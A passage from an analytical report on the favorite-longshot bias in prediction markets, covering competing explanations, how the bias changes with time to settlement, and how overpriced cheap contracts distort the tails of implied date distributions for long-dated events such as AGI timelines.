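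He and Treich showed in 2017 that log utility is a special case. As Bürgi and colleagues summarize it, the result fails for every other utility function in the same standard family. An invented example gives an idea of how much this matters for a cheap contract. Suppose 5% of traders think the chance is 10%, the other 95% think it is 1%, and all are equally rich. Their average belief is 1.45%. The price depends on their attitude to risk, measured here by the usual coefficient of relative risk aversion:

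| Attitude to risk | Coefficient | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Manski's traders, who stake everything | 0 | 5.0 cents |
| Mild caution | 0.5 | 2.2 cents |
| Log utility | 1 | 1.45 cents |
| More caution | 2 | 1.2 cents |

Apart from Manski's extreme case, every price is within a percentage point of the average belief, so "usually close" is fair. But the price under mild caution is still 50% too high, which matters to someone asking how unlikely an outcome is. Log utility is also a doubtful description of the people who use these exchanges. The median trade on Kalshi is $35, and Bürgi and colleagues think people betting so little are very unlikely to follow the log-utility rule.

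### A model of Kalshi's traders

Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which people differ in their beliefs and choose whether to be makers or takers. Suppose Yes is offered at 12 cents and someone is bidding 8 cents. A taker pays 12 cents plus a fee of about 0.7 cents. A maker who joins the bid pays no fee but finds a seller only 60% of the time.

Someone who thinks the chance is 15% expects to gain about 2.3 cents by buying immediately and 0.6 × (15 − 8) = 4.2 cents by posting an offer, so she posts. Someone who thinks it is 25% expects to gain 12.3 cents by buying immediately and 10.2 cents by posting, so she buys. Traders switch from posting to buying when they think the chance is about 20%. The same reasoning applies to No, and people with beliefs in the middle post offers on both sides. Takers therefore hold more extreme views and get worse prices, so they lose more.

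This sorting explains why takers do worse than makers, but not why makers also lose money on cheap contracts. For that, Bürgi and colleagues needed a shared error. If the true chance is *p*, they assume that people's beliefs are spread around an average of

*p* + *β*(0.5 − *p*).

People are right on average when *β* is zero, and their average belief is too close to 50% when it is positive. Bürgi and colleagues tried many combinations of the spread of beliefs, the chance that a maker finds a partner, and *β*. They compared the returns each combination predicted with the actual returns of makers and takers in ten price bands. *β* was between 0.06 and 0.12 in all of the best-fitting 5% of combinations, and no version with *β* = 0 fitted well. When they set *β* to zero in their preferred version, makers profited at every price, and most on cheap contracts, the reverse of what happened on Kalshi.

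Bürgi and colleagues call the error modest, and it is modest in the middle of the range. With *β* = 0.09, people take a 40% chance for 40.9% on average. The error is much larger near zero, where people take a 1% chance for 5.4% and think an impossible event has a 4.5% chance of happening. The formula can't be right there, because it implies that contracts on near-impossible events would hardly ever trade at 1 cent. The model also assumes that traders' beliefs have a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points at every probability, so when the true chance is 1%, almost a third of traders believe the chance is below zero. Bürgi and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is highly simplified, but say that impossible beliefs are uncommon and have little influence on the results.

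The estimate of *β* also depends on how people size their bets. In the Kalshi model, everyone buys the same number of contracts, so the price settles near the middle of people's beliefs. In Manski's model, everyone spends the same number of dollars, and a dollar buys 19 times as many contracts at 5 cents as at 95. That alone can lift the price of a longshot above the median belief. A version of the Kalshi model with equal dollar stakes might need a smaller *β*, or none. The Kalshi model also doesn't allow for a taste for long odds. If Kalshi's users have such a taste, it would appear in the estimates as misjudgment.

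The model also omits the minimum price and the wait for settlement, both of which matter for cheap contracts that run for years. Its prices can take any value, but all the trades in the data took place at whole cents, so some of what looks like misjudgment could come from prices that couldn't go below 1 cent. Its traders all act once, at the same moment, so none of them has money tied up while waiting for settlement. The value of *β* describes contracts in their last ten days and can't account for any extra overpricing when settlement is years away.

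### Is the bias a charge for liquidity?

*Mechanisms, Efficiency and Probabilistic Accuracy of Scalable Prediction Markets* (Bergring, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Aalto University in Finland, takes the opposite view. Makers risk being left with a contract that turns out badly, and they sometimes trade with people who know more than they do, so they will keep posting offers only if they earn something for it. On this account, the favorite-longshot bias is their compensation, and price steps and fees produce it without any error of judgment. Bergring adds that if prices were perfectly accurate, nobody would have a reason to gather information. The thesis reviews existing work, has no data of its own, and takes its main argument from a 2025 article by Hegarty and Whelan on betting exchanges.

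A simple case shows how much a spread can explain. Suppose an event has a 5.5% chance, the bid is 5 cents and the ask is 6:

| Trader | Pays | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Taker buying Yes | 6 cents | −8.3% |
| Taker buying No | 95 cents | −0.5% |
| Maker buying Yes | 5 cents | +10% |
| Maker buying No | 94 cents | +0.5% |

Takers lose a larger share of their money on the longshot than on the favorite, so their returns show a favorite-longshot bias even though the midpoint, 5.5 cents, is exactly right and nobody has made a mistake. But makers should profit on both sides, with the highest percentage returns when they buy longshots.

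Three of these four predictions hold on Polymarket when every contract has equal weight. Takers lost heavily on longshots and only 0.5% on favorites, and makers gained 0.6% on favorites. The fourth prediction fails because makers who bought longshots lost money, as they did on Kalshi. When purchases are weighted by dollars, takers who bought favorites made a profit, so that prediction fails too. A charge for liquidity can't explain why makers, who are supposed to receive it, lose money on longshots.

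The explanation still fails when fees are included. Longshot buyers on Polymarket lost money even where there was no reported fee, although their loss per dollar could be due to chance. These returns exclude any fees buyers paid, so a fee could affect them only by changing the price. In most versions of Whelan's model, fees make longshots slightly too cheap rather than too expensive.

Bergring's argument explains why the bias survives better than why it arises. Makers on Kalshi who bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, but the standard deviation of their returns was 33%. They would need about 650 independent contracts before the average gain exceeded its 95% margin of error. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that some investors may regard 2.6% as no more than fair pay for that risk. They add that traders may not have known about the bias, and that most Kalshi markets are too small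 to interest professionals. In their data, even the busiest tenth of contracts averaged only about $526,000 in total trading.

The evidence suggests that the bias has more than one cause. Spreads account for part of takers' losses, especially when every contract is weighted equally. But buyers who post limit orders and wait also lose, so something else raises the price itself. It could be misjudgment, a taste for long odds or disagreement among people who bet similar amounts of money. The racetrack evidence favors misjudgment over a taste for risk, but nobody has run a comparable test on Kalshi or Polymarket.

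### Correcting a price

The cause of the bias matters when a contract is unlike those in the Kalshi or Polymarket data, or when the question is what traders believe. To estimate a probability from a contract that resembles those in the data, one can subtract the average error at its price, whatever the cause. For a contract at 5 cents, this gives 3.3% to 4.5%.

| Cause | What traders believe when the price is 5 cents | How to correct the price |
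|---|---|---|
| Misjudged chances | About 5%, which is too high | Lower it to get the true chance, but leave it alone to report opinion |
| Taste for long odds | Less than 5% | Lower it for both purposes, and more where buyers want a thrill |
| Sellers' fear of insiders | Less than 5%, if 5 cents is the ask | Lower the ask, and more where somebody could know the answer early |
| Private tips in a betting pool | Each bettor knows only her own tip | Move the price away from 50%, and further when there are many informed bettors |
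| Disagreement | Anything from 0.25% to 9.75% on average | Find out what people believe and how much they bet |
| Charge for liquidity | About the midpoint of bid and ask | Use the midpoint and stop there |

The Kalshi model is not precise enough to distinguish a 2% chance from an impossible event when a contract costs 5 cents. If that price were the average belief, the true chance would be (5 − 50*β*)/(1 − *β*) percent, which is 2.1% when *β* is 0.06, 0.5% when it is 0.09 and −1.1% when it is 0.12. All three values of *β* fit the returns on Kalshi about equally well. The measured frequencies are a better guide, but they come mostly from contracts that settled quickly. Applying them to a contract with years to run assumes that the bias stays the same size as the wait gets longer.

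## Is the bias larger when settlement is far away?

Someone who sells a 3-cent contract gives up more interest the longer she waits for settlement, so longshots should be most overpriced when settlement is far off. The best test of this is *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013), which uses 512,612 trades from Intrade, an online exchange that has since closed. The trades come from 1,787 markets that opened between August 2002 and February 2007. These markets ran for 27 to 649 days, with an average of 205.

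Many of these markets depended on one another. If two candidates want the same Senate seat, for example, only one of their contracts can pay. Page and Clemen therefore sorted the markets into 597 independent groups and drew ten trades at random from each, so that a presidential election with tens of thousands of trades counted no more than an Academy Award. They then estimated how often contracts at each price paid out:

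| Price | All markets | Political markets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| 80 cents | 87.4% | 92.8% |

These figures combine trades from every stage of a market's life. When Page and Clemen separated the trades by time left until settlement, prices were fairly accurate close to settlement, and the bias was strongest with more than 100 days to go. This pattern partly reflects subject matter, because markets outside sports and politics lasted at most 107 days. Almost all trades made more than 100 days before settlement were therefore in those two subjects, and political markets had the strongest bias. But the bias was also larger further from settlement within both the political and non-political groups, and in a regression that controlled for subject.

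The regression gives a rough idea of what the wait does to a cheap contract. It relates the price *p* to the true chance *q* by

*p*/(1 − *p*) = 0.94 × (*q*/(1 − *q*))^*γ*,

where *γ* starts at 0.88 and falls by 0.001 for each day left. For a contract at 3 cents, this implies a true chance of 2.0% at settlement, 1.2% with 100 days left and 0.7% with 200 days left. Page and Clemen print the daily change to one significant digit, so rounding alone could put the last figure anywhere from 0.3% to 1.2%.

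The formula is useless for contracts that run for several years. At 880 days *γ* reaches zero, so every event would trade at about 48 cents regardless of its probability. Beyond 880 days, more likely events would trade at lower prices than less likely ones.

### Too large for ordinary interest

A trader who bought No at 80 cents when it was worth 84.7 cents, and held it for 205 days, would have earned nearly 11% a year. Anyone who turned that down must have had an alternative that paid much more than a savings account. Page and Clemen got a similar result when they tested a rule on the later half of their markets, buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every contract priced below. The rule earned 9.55% on average, and the gain disappeared only for traders who discounted future money by 25%.

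Intrade paid bank interest on balances above $20,000, but the bias remained. Page and Clemen suggest that this rate was too low for good traders, who could make just over 10% by earning 2% on each of five bets in a row. People who enjoy betting would also rather not tie up their money.

To see where the price settles when everyone thinks this way, Page and Clemen added a wait to Manski's model, in which traders stake everything on the side that looks better. As the wait gets longer, sellers of a cheap contract drop out faster than buyers, and the price rises until enough sellers return. Suppose traders' beliefs average 5%, with most people below that and a thinning tail of optimists above it (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19). The model gives these prices:

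| Growth of money elsewhere before settlement | Time this takes at 4% a year | Price |
|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | 11.0 cents |
| 10% | 2.4 years | 12.1 cents |
| 20% | 4.6 years | 17.0 cents |

The optimists' stakes push the price to 11 cents even with no wait for settlement. A wait of 2.4 years adds only about a cent, but a wait of 4.6 years adds six, because nobody will then sell below 16.7 cents, however unlikely they think the event is.

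If savings earn 5%, nobody in the model should sell a contract below about 5 cents with a year to go, but people on Intrade did. Page and Clemen also found that prices very close to zero looked accurate, even though their model predicts the most distortion there. They suspect that the traders who remain at such prices like to gamble or want to influence how others interpret the price. But their estimates are of little use for judging 3-cent contracts specifically, because the estimate at each price also uses trades at prices up to 10 cents away.

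### A two-year wait in a simulation

*Long-Term Prediction Markets* (Antweiler, 2012) describes the same two effects: a long wait drives traders away, and it shifts the price because the two sides have different amounts of money at risk. As a remedy, Antweiler proposed that the exchange invest each trader's cash in a portfolio that suits their attitude to risk.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) extended Antweiler's model to traders who could buy shares instead. With a safe return of 4% and an expected 10% on shares, a contract on an event two years away with a 5% chance should trade at 11.5 cents. Maresca then ran 400 simulated markets, each with ten traders played by GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. The event's true chance was 5% in half of the markets and 95% in the other half. Each trader saw 200 random draws as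 a clue to the true chance, then traded for ten rounds.

| Time to settlement | Interest on positions | Average pricing error | Share of wealth in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | No | 2.0 points | 74.9% |
| 2 years | No | 2.8 points | 16.9% |
| 2 years | Yes | 2.1 points | 61.6% |

The two-year wait drove most of the money out of the market but made prices only 0.7 points less accurate, about a tenth of what the model predicted. This supports the earlier point that a few patient sellers can hold a price down. But the simulation left out several things that could keep longshots expensive, including traders with a taste for long odds and an actual two-year wait during which a better bet might come along. The error also counts prices that are too low, so it doesn't measure overpricing directly.

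Maresca misreads Page and Clemen as finding a bias of 4.7 to 10.9 points in contracts with over 100 days left, and compares the 0.7 points with that range. The 4.7 points is the error for contracts priced at 20 cents across all horizons. The 10.9 is the percentage of political contracts priced at 20 cents that paid out, so the error for those contracts is 9.1 points.

### More than a month out on Kalshi

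*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), the largest recent study to break results down by horizon, covers 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le estimated a slope for each subject and each stage before closing. The slope is 1 when prices are accurate and above 1 when they are too close to 50 cents. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 when closing was more than a month away.

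This table converts Le's slopes into the chance of Yes they imply for a contract priced at 5 cents. The conversion ignores a second term in Le's regression, which measures a general tendency to overpay or underpay for Yes. The table shows how the pattern changes with time to settlement and shouldn't be used to correct prices.

| Subject on Kalshi | Last hour | 2 days to a week | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|
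| Politics | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Sports | 3.8% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Cryptocurrency | 5.1% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Finance | 5.6% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Weather | 11.6% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Entertainment | 8.4% | 4.1% | 5.6% |

In most subjects, longshots look more overpriced when settlement is more than a month away than when it is near. The interest sellers give up by locking up their money is a poor explanation for much of this. In politics, the bias is already at full strength two days to a week before closing, when a seller gives up almost no interest. In sports, the bias appears mainly more than a month before closing, but it is too large for lost interest to explain. At 4% annual interest, selling a contract with a 0.6% chance for 5 cents would be worthwhile unless settlement was more than about 14 months away.

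The last column probably also contains different kinds of sports contracts, because an exchange lists a single game a few days ahead and the winner of a championship many months ahead. People may bet on the two differently. About half of the variation in Le's estimated slopes is estimation error. Le also left out all prices below 5 cents, so the estimates don't include contracts at 3 cents.

### Two days and ten minutes

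Some studies measure the time to settlement in hours. In *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, Qiu and Qiu (2026) followed 21,697 contracts on the daily high temperature in ten cities, from 48 hours to one hour before the peak. Contracts priced up to 10 cents were overpriced by about 0.9 points at 48 hours and slightly underpriced three to nine hours before the peak. Contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents were overpriced by much more, about 10 points at six hours, whereas the usual bias underprices favorites.

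At 4% a year, tying up 97 cents for two days costs about 0.02 cents. That is too little to explain an error of 0.9 points, so the longshots in this study must have been overpriced for another reason, perhaps because people overrate unlikely temperatures until the forecast becomes more certain. The error was also too small to exploit. Qiu and Qiu simulated selling these longshots in July 2026, 30 to 48 hours ahead, and the sellers lost 0.13% before fees, which is indistinguishable from breaking even.

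Moshrefi found that Kalshi's sports prices are accurate for most of a game but become very inaccurate in the last ten minutes. Hockey teams priced at 40 cents in those minutes almost never won. Bürgi and colleagues cite a similar result from Page (2012), who found that losing teams on Intrade were too expensive in the last 15 minutes. Interest over such short periods is too small to explain these errors. Moshrefi suggests that people who have bet on the losing team buy contracts on the leading team to limit their losses. But that would make the leading team too expensive, and in the data it was too cheap.

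Part of the effect may arise because Moshrefi measures time backward from the end of the game. If a trailing hockey team ties the score near the end, the game goes to overtime, and trades from before the tie no longer fall in the last ten minutes. Trades in the last ten minutes therefore come disproportionately from games without a comeback.

Here are the horizons side by side:

| Source | Farthest from settlement | Cheap contracts |
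|---|---|---|
| Moshrefi | A group of 0.17 days (4 hours) or more | Most overpriced in the last ten minutes |
| Qiu and Qiu | 2 days | Slightly overpriced at two days, not in the last hours |
| Bürgi and colleagues | 10 days | Overpriced |
| Le | A group of over a month, with no stated maximum | More overpriced over a month out in most subjects |
| Page and Clemen | 649 days | Most overpriced beyond 100 days |
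| Maresca (simulation) | 730 days | Prices slightly less accurate |

Most of the disagreement between studies disappears when all their horizons are expressed in days. Only two studies, Le's and Page and Clemen's, observed real contracts over periods long enough for interest to matter, and both found a larger bias at long horizons. The errors in the last hours and minutes before settlement have other causes and are not evidence about the pricing of a contract for the 2030s.

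### Contracts that settle early

Dated contracts have a timing problem much like the one in hockey, because they can settle early as Yes but not as No. Suppose 100 one-year contracts trade at 10 cents, the price is exactly right, and the ten events that happen are spread evenly over the year. If a researcher measures time backward from the day each contract closed, five of the Yes contracts have less than six months to run, and all five pay. The other 95 contracts have more than six months to run, and only five of those pay, or 5.3%. The price of these longer contracts therefore looks nearly twice as high as it should be, even though it was right.

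Le measures time to the contract's close, and Page and Clemen measure time to its expiration. If those dates moved earlier when an event happened early, some of the bias they found at long horizons could be an artifact of this kind. Contracts that settle on a fixed date, such as election contracts, don't have this problem.

Leaving out contracts that are still open causes an error in the other direction. Suppose 1,000 contracts on unrelated events opened at the start of 2025 with a deadline at the end of 2029, each with a 5% chance of paying, spread evenly over the five years. By the end of 2026, about 20 have paid and 980 are still open. If a study included only settled contracts, all the contracts in it would have paid.

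To avoid both errors, a researcher has to measure time to the original deadline and wait until that deadline has passed. This rules out most contracts that resemble those on AGI. In February 2026 Maresca noted that no market with a horizon longer than a year and a half had settled since Kalshi and Polymarket began paying interest on positions. The long-horizon evidence therefore comes mostly from exchanges and periods in which most sellers earned no interest while they waited.

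### How many settled contracts would be enough?

Suppose contracts at 3 cents, priced at least a year before their deadline, really have a 1% chance. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard formula for the number of independent contracts is

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97) + 0.84 × √(0.01 × 0.99)) / 0.02]² ≈ 437.

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false alarm, the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection, and the 0.02 is the bias of two percentage points. About 13 of the 437 contracts would pay out if the price were right, and four or five if the true chance were 1%. Six or fewer payouts would be good evidence of overpricing.

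The 437 contracts have to be about separate events. Several AGI contracts with different deadlines, or a thousand trades in one of them, add little, because a single announcement could decide them all. When Le allowed for trades that depend on the same event, the standard errors became about 50 times larger. Since precision grows with the square root of the sample size, 2,500 trades provided about as much information as one independent trade.

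Even the Intrade data are too small for this test, which requires 437 groups that each have a 3-cent contract with a year to run. The data contain 597 groups, but the 214 outside sports and politics had no market longer than 107 days. The remaining 383 would be too few even if they all had such a contract, and the average market lasted only 205 days.

Smaller biases take far more data to detect. If 3-cent contracts pay out 2% of the time, a researcher would need about 2,050 events to detect the one-point bias. To show that a longer wait makes the bias worse, the researcher would also have to compare long-dated contracts with ones close to settlement. If 3-cent contracts pay out 2% of the time near settlement and 1% of the time a year out, it would take about 1,280 long-dated events to tell them apart, even if the short-term rate were known exactly.

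For now, the errors measured in contracts' last ten days are a reasonable starting point for an AGI contract, but the longer wait could add to them, especially where the exchange pays no interest on sellers' money.

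## How do overpriced cheap contracts change the ends of an implied date distribution?

Most of the probabilities in a cumulative ladder are differences between two prices. If both prices are too high by the same amount, the difference is still right. Errors don't cancel this way at the two ends, because the early tail is the price of the first contract and the late tail is a dollar minus the price of the last one. The ladders below are invented, so the true chances are known and can be compared with the ones the prices imply.

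### A pull toward 50 cents

Let *q* be the true chance of an event and *p* the price of Yes. Suppose that every price is pulled part of the way toward one half, whatever the cause:

*p* = *q* + *b*(0.5 − *q*).

When *b* is 0.1, each price moves a tenth of the way to 50 cents, so a 10% chance trades at 14 cents and an 80% chance at 77 cents.

For a period between two rungs with true chances *q*₁ and *q*₂, the implied probability is

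*p*₂ − *p*₁ = (1 − *b*)(*q*₂ − *q*₁),

so every middle period shrinks by the same factor, 1 − *b*. The early tail is too large by *b*(0.5 − *q*₁), where *q*₁ now belongs to the first rung. This is positive whenever the first rung is below 50%. If the last rung has a true chance *q*ₙ, the late tail reads

1 − *p*ₙ = (1 − *q*ₙ) + *b*(*q*ₙ − 0.5).

The second term is positive only if the last rung is priced above 50%. Below that, the last rung is overpriced, so the late tail is too small.

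Here are two ladders with *b* = 0.1. The likely event has the same chances as in the report's first ladder (10%, 40% and 80%), and the unlikely event has chances of 2%, 10% and 40%.

| Period | Likely event: true | Likely event: implied | Unlikely event: true | Unlikely event: implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 (early tail) | 10% | 14% | 2% | 6.8% |
| 2028 or 2029 | 30% | 27% | 8% | 7.2% |
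| 2030 to 2034 | 40% | 36% | 30% | 27% |
| 2035 or later, or never (late tail) | 20% | 23% | 60% | 59% |

With the likely event, the middle periods lose 7 points to the two tails. With the unlikely event, the early tail gains 4.8 points, one of them from the late tail and the rest from the middle. Someone who assumes that markets always exaggerate both ends would correct the late tail in the second case in the wrong direction.

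A pull of 0.1 is large. The straight line Bürgi and colleagues fitted to non-exclusive Kalshi contracts has the same form, and solving it for the price gives a pull of about 0.035 toward 51 cents. With that pull, the tails of the likely event would read 11.4% and 21%, close to their true values, but an early tail of 1% would still read 2.7%. The pull may also vary over a contract's life, because calibration can change as expiry nears, as it did in the sports contracts Moshrefi studied.

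Readers can't detect this distortion from the prices alone. It narrows the gaps between prices without reversing their order, so contracts with later dates still cost more than those with earlier dates, and no riskless trade would correct the prices.

The excess also falls entirely in the first period, wherever the exchange ends that period. Suppose the exchange adds a "before February 2027" contract, with a true chance of 0.1%, to the likely event's ladder. It trades at about 5.1 cents. The 14% before 2028 now splits into 5.1% for the first month and 8.9% for the rest of the year, when the true figures are 0.1% and 9.9%. All the excess is now in the first month, and the implied chance for the remaining months is slightly too low.

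### A pull that grows with the deadline

Waiting for settlement has a similar effect, except that it is stronger for later rungs. With a discount factor *D*, traders who care only about average profit have no reason to trade at any price between *qD* and 1 − (1 − *q*)*D*. If the price settles in the middle of that range, it is

*p* = *Dq* + (1 − *D*)/2,

which is the earlier formula with *b* = 1 − *D*.

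With five years to run and money earning 4% a year elsewhere, *D* is 0.822 and the pull toward 50 cents is 0.178. If the last rung has a true chance of 90%, it trades at about 83 cents, so the implied late tail is 17% instead of 10%. If its true chance is 40%, it trades at about 42 cents, and the implied late tail is 58% instead of 60%.

Because each rung has its own pull, middle periods no longer shrink by a common factor, and some of them grow. Take the unlikely event again, with rungs one, three and five years away:

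| Period | True | Price of the rung that ends it | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2% | 3.8 cents | 3.8% |
| Years 2 and 3 | 8% | 14.4 cents | 10.6% |
| Years 4 and 5 | 30% | 41.8 cents | 27.3% |
| Later or never | 60% | none | 58.2% |

The second period's implied probability has grown by a third, because the three-year rung is still far below 50% and its pull is almost three times that of the one-year rung. For an impossible event, the three rungs would trade at about 1.9, 5.6 and 8.9 cents, and a reader would see a steady chance of just under 2% a year. A real but remote hazard would look the same, but here the figure comes from the interest rate and is about half of 4%.

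The result depends on assuming the midpoint price. For the 90% rung, the price could be anywhere from 74 to 92 cents, which puts the late tail between 26% and 8%. At 92 cents, even this late tail is too small.

The midpoint rises if Yes pays as soon as the event happens instead of at the deadline, because buyers of Yes give up less interest. Suppose an event within the five years is equally likely to come at any moment in them. Buyers will then pay up to 82 cents for the 90% rung instead of 74, which raises the midpoint to 87 cents and lowers the late tail from 17% to 13%. For the 40% rung, the late tail falls from 58% to 56.5%. The dividing line also rises, so the late tail is too large only if the last rung's true chance is above about 66%.

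Interest on positions reduces all of these distortions. If the exchange pays 3.5% and cash elsewhere earns 4%, the midpoint for the 90% rung is about 89 cents, which implies a late tail of 11%.

### Empty years and sudden jumps

So far prices could take any value. On a one-cent grid, a smooth distribution breaks up into lumps near its ends. Suppose the chance of an event rises a little each year, and each rung trades at the lowest whole cent that isn't below its true value:

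| Year | True chance that year | True chance by the end of it | Price | Implied chance that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1 cent | 1% |
| 2028 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1 cent | 0% |
| 2029 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2 cents | 1% |
| 2030 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 2 cents | 0% |
| 2031 | 0.7% | 2.5% | 3 cents | 1% |
| 2032 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 4 cents | 1% |

The prices imply that the event might happen in 2027 or 2029 but can't happen in 2028 or 2030. A small change in belief can then move the implied chance from one year to another. If the chance of the event by the end of 2028 rises from 0.7% to 1.1%, the price of that contract goes from 1 cent to 2. The implied chance for 2028 jumps from zero to 1%, and the chance for 2029 drops from 1% to zero, although nobody has learned anything that rules out 2029.

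In Kalshi's economic ladders, two rungs sometimes had the same price. Diercks and colleagues report that this happens mostly near the tails, because prices can't go below 1 cent or above 99 cents. They assign the probability to the outcome nearer the most likely one when two rungs tie. If "before 2028", "before 2029" and "before 2030" all trade at 1 cent on a date ladder, subtracting adjacent prices puts the whole 1% before 2028, while their rule would put it in 2029. The total is the same, but the earliest date with any probability is at least a year later.

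Wide bid-ask spreads also add noise. For Kalshi's economic contracts, *Do Prediction Markets Forecast Cryptocurrency Volatility?* (2026) gives a spread of roughly two cents near a price of 50 cents and five cents at the tails. (Dubach's figures for Polymarket show the opposite pattern, with narrower spreads in cents on cheap contracts.) A five-cent spread is wider than the price differences between rungs that a reader wants to measure. If the first three rungs have bids and asks of 1 and 6 cents, 1 and 4 cents, and 2 and 6 cents, their midpoints are 3.5, 2.5 and 4 cents, so the second period has an implied probability of −1%.

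Two common repairs for out-of-order prices give different early tails. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* sets negative probabilities to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 100%. In this example, that keeps the early tail at about 3.5% and raises the chance by the second deadline from the 2.5% implied by that contract's midpoint to the same figure. Diercks and colleagues work outward from the most likely outcome, so the contract nearer the middle takes precedence and the early tail can be no more than 2.5%. Setting negatives to zero always keeps the higher of two cheap prices that are out of order, which makes it the worse choice if cheap prices are already too high.

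### Fifteen unlikely periods at a cent each

On an exclusive ladder, every cheap rung can have its own error, and the errors add up. For example, a ladder might have twenty rungs, one for each year from 2027 to 2045 and one for everything later, including never. The five years from 2029 to 2033 have a true chance of 19.1% each, or 95.5% together. The other fifteen rungs have a true chance of 0.3% each, or 4.5% together.

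If contracts for the five likely years trade at their true value and the fifteen unlikely contracts trade at 1 cent each, the prices total 95.5 + 15 = 110.5 cents. The usual fix is to divide every price by the total, which gives the unlikely contracts 15/110.5 = 13.6% of the probability, three times their true share. Both ends of the distribution are then too large, with the two years before 2029 at 1.8% instead of 0.6% and the thirteen contracts after 2033 at 11.8% instead of 3.9%.

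Dividing each price by the total would be right if every price were too high by the same percentage. Here the whole excess is in the cheap contracts, but most of the correction comes out of the likely years, whose combined probability drops from 95.5% to 86.4%. Bookmakers' odds pose the same problem because their implied probabilities also add up to more than 100%. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) notes that proportional rescaling assumes there is no favorite-longshot bias, and finds the bias at all five bookmakers it examines.

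Other conversions take more from the cheap outcomes. One raises every price to the same power, chosen so that the results total 100%. Another works backward through Shin's model of a bookmaker who fears insiders. *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* (2018) compared Shin's method with plain rescaling over ten seasons of Spanish football and seven bookmakers, and rescaling tended to give draws a higher chance. Applied to the invented ladder, the methods give these results:

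| Method | Share of the fifteen unlikely rungs |
|---|---|
| Prices as they stand | 15 cents of 110.5 |
| Divide by the total | 13.6% |
| Raise to a common power (1.049) | 12.0% |
| Shin's model (0.6% insiders) | 10.4% |
| True chance | 4.5% |

None of these corrections comes close, because each assumes a smooth relationship between price and probability, and the error here comes from the 1-cent price floor. The only correction that works is to treat each 1-cent price as a probability somewhere between zero and 1%.

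### Could such a total last?

If people were really bidding 1 cent for each of the fifteen unlikely rungs and full value for the other five, anyone could profit by buying No on all twenty rungs, which would cost $18.895. Nineteen of those contracts must pay $1 each, for a total of $19, so the profit would be 10.5 cents before fees.

Polymarket lets traders convert such a set into cash immediately. It has no matching operation for a set of Yes contracts that costs less than a dollar, so the owner has to hold that set until settlement. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, replayed the order books for sampled hours between April 14 and May 19, 2026. They found 36 episodes in which No contracts were cheap enough to convert at a profit after fees, and 2,098 in which the mispricing ran the other way. In a sample from before Polymarket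 offered the conversion, the two kinds were about equally common. Much else about the exchange changed between the samples, so the comparison doesn't prove that the conversion caused the shift. Still, bids on Polymarket that add up to well over a dollar should be rare and brief.

The total of 110.5 cents can still persist, because the prices in it need not all be bids. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, a riskless profit exists only if the bids total more than a dollar or the asks total less. In the invented ladder, sellers ask 1 cent for each unlikely rung and nobody bids, so the bids total at most 95.5 cents and the asks at least 110.5, and neither condition is met. A site that shows last trades could display the full 110.5. A site that shows midpoints and counts a missing bid as zero would display 103, and rescaling would leave the unlikely rungs with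 7.3%. The same order book can therefore make the unlikely periods look three times too likely or about one and a half times, depending on which price the reader uses.

In records of past trades, the Yes prices of mutually exclusive outcomes often don't add up to a dollar. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,578 sets of such outcomes on Polymarket from April 2024 to April 2025. In 662 of them, the Yes prices added up to noticeably more or less than a dollar at least once. But these were average trade prices, carried forward for up to two and a half hours, and not offers that anyone could have accepted together. A contract that had not traded for longer than that counted as zero, which would erase the stale 1-cent prices that matter here. The count is therefore weak evidence of how often price floors inflate a total.

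### Does the number of rungs matter?

A pull toward 50 cents can't describe a long exclusive ladder. With twenty rungs and *b* = 0.1, the prices would total $1.90. There is evidence for a gentler pull, toward 1/*N* on a ladder of *N* rungs. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, 2013) reports this pattern in a two-hour laboratory market and in a several-week experiment with bets on basketball and World Cup football. Data from markets on economic statistics and from horse races also fitted it. According to Caltech, the racing data covered 6.3 million starts, and bettors overrated longshots more when fewer horses were running, as a pull toward 1/*N* would predict. Sonnemann and colleagues concede that a specialized theory might explain any one of the four results, but say that no rival explains them all.

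With this pull, the price of each rung is

*p* = *q* + *b*(1/*N* − *q*).

The prices always total exactly a dollar, because the amounts added to the cheap rungs equal the amounts taken from the others. This makes the bias harder to notice than a floor, since there is no excess to rescale and no riskless profit. In the twenty-rung ladder with *b* = 0.1, each unlikely rung rises from 0.3% to 0.77%, and the fifteen together total 11.6% instead of 4.5%.

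The implied distribution also depends on how the exchange divides the calendar into rungs. If it replaced the fifteen unlikely rungs with a single rung for "any other time", *N* would be six, and that rung would trade at 5.7 cents. Splitting it into fifteen doubles the apparent probability of those dates, even though people know nothing new. On a cumulative ladder, each rung is a separate question with two answers, so 1/*N* is one half and the formula from the start of this section applies.

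### The mean date and the median date

People often reduce a distribution to one date, such as the median. A pull toward one half doesn't change a 50% chance, so it doesn't move the median. In the likely event's ladder, the median is early April 2031 with or without the pull, assuming probability is again spread evenly within each period.

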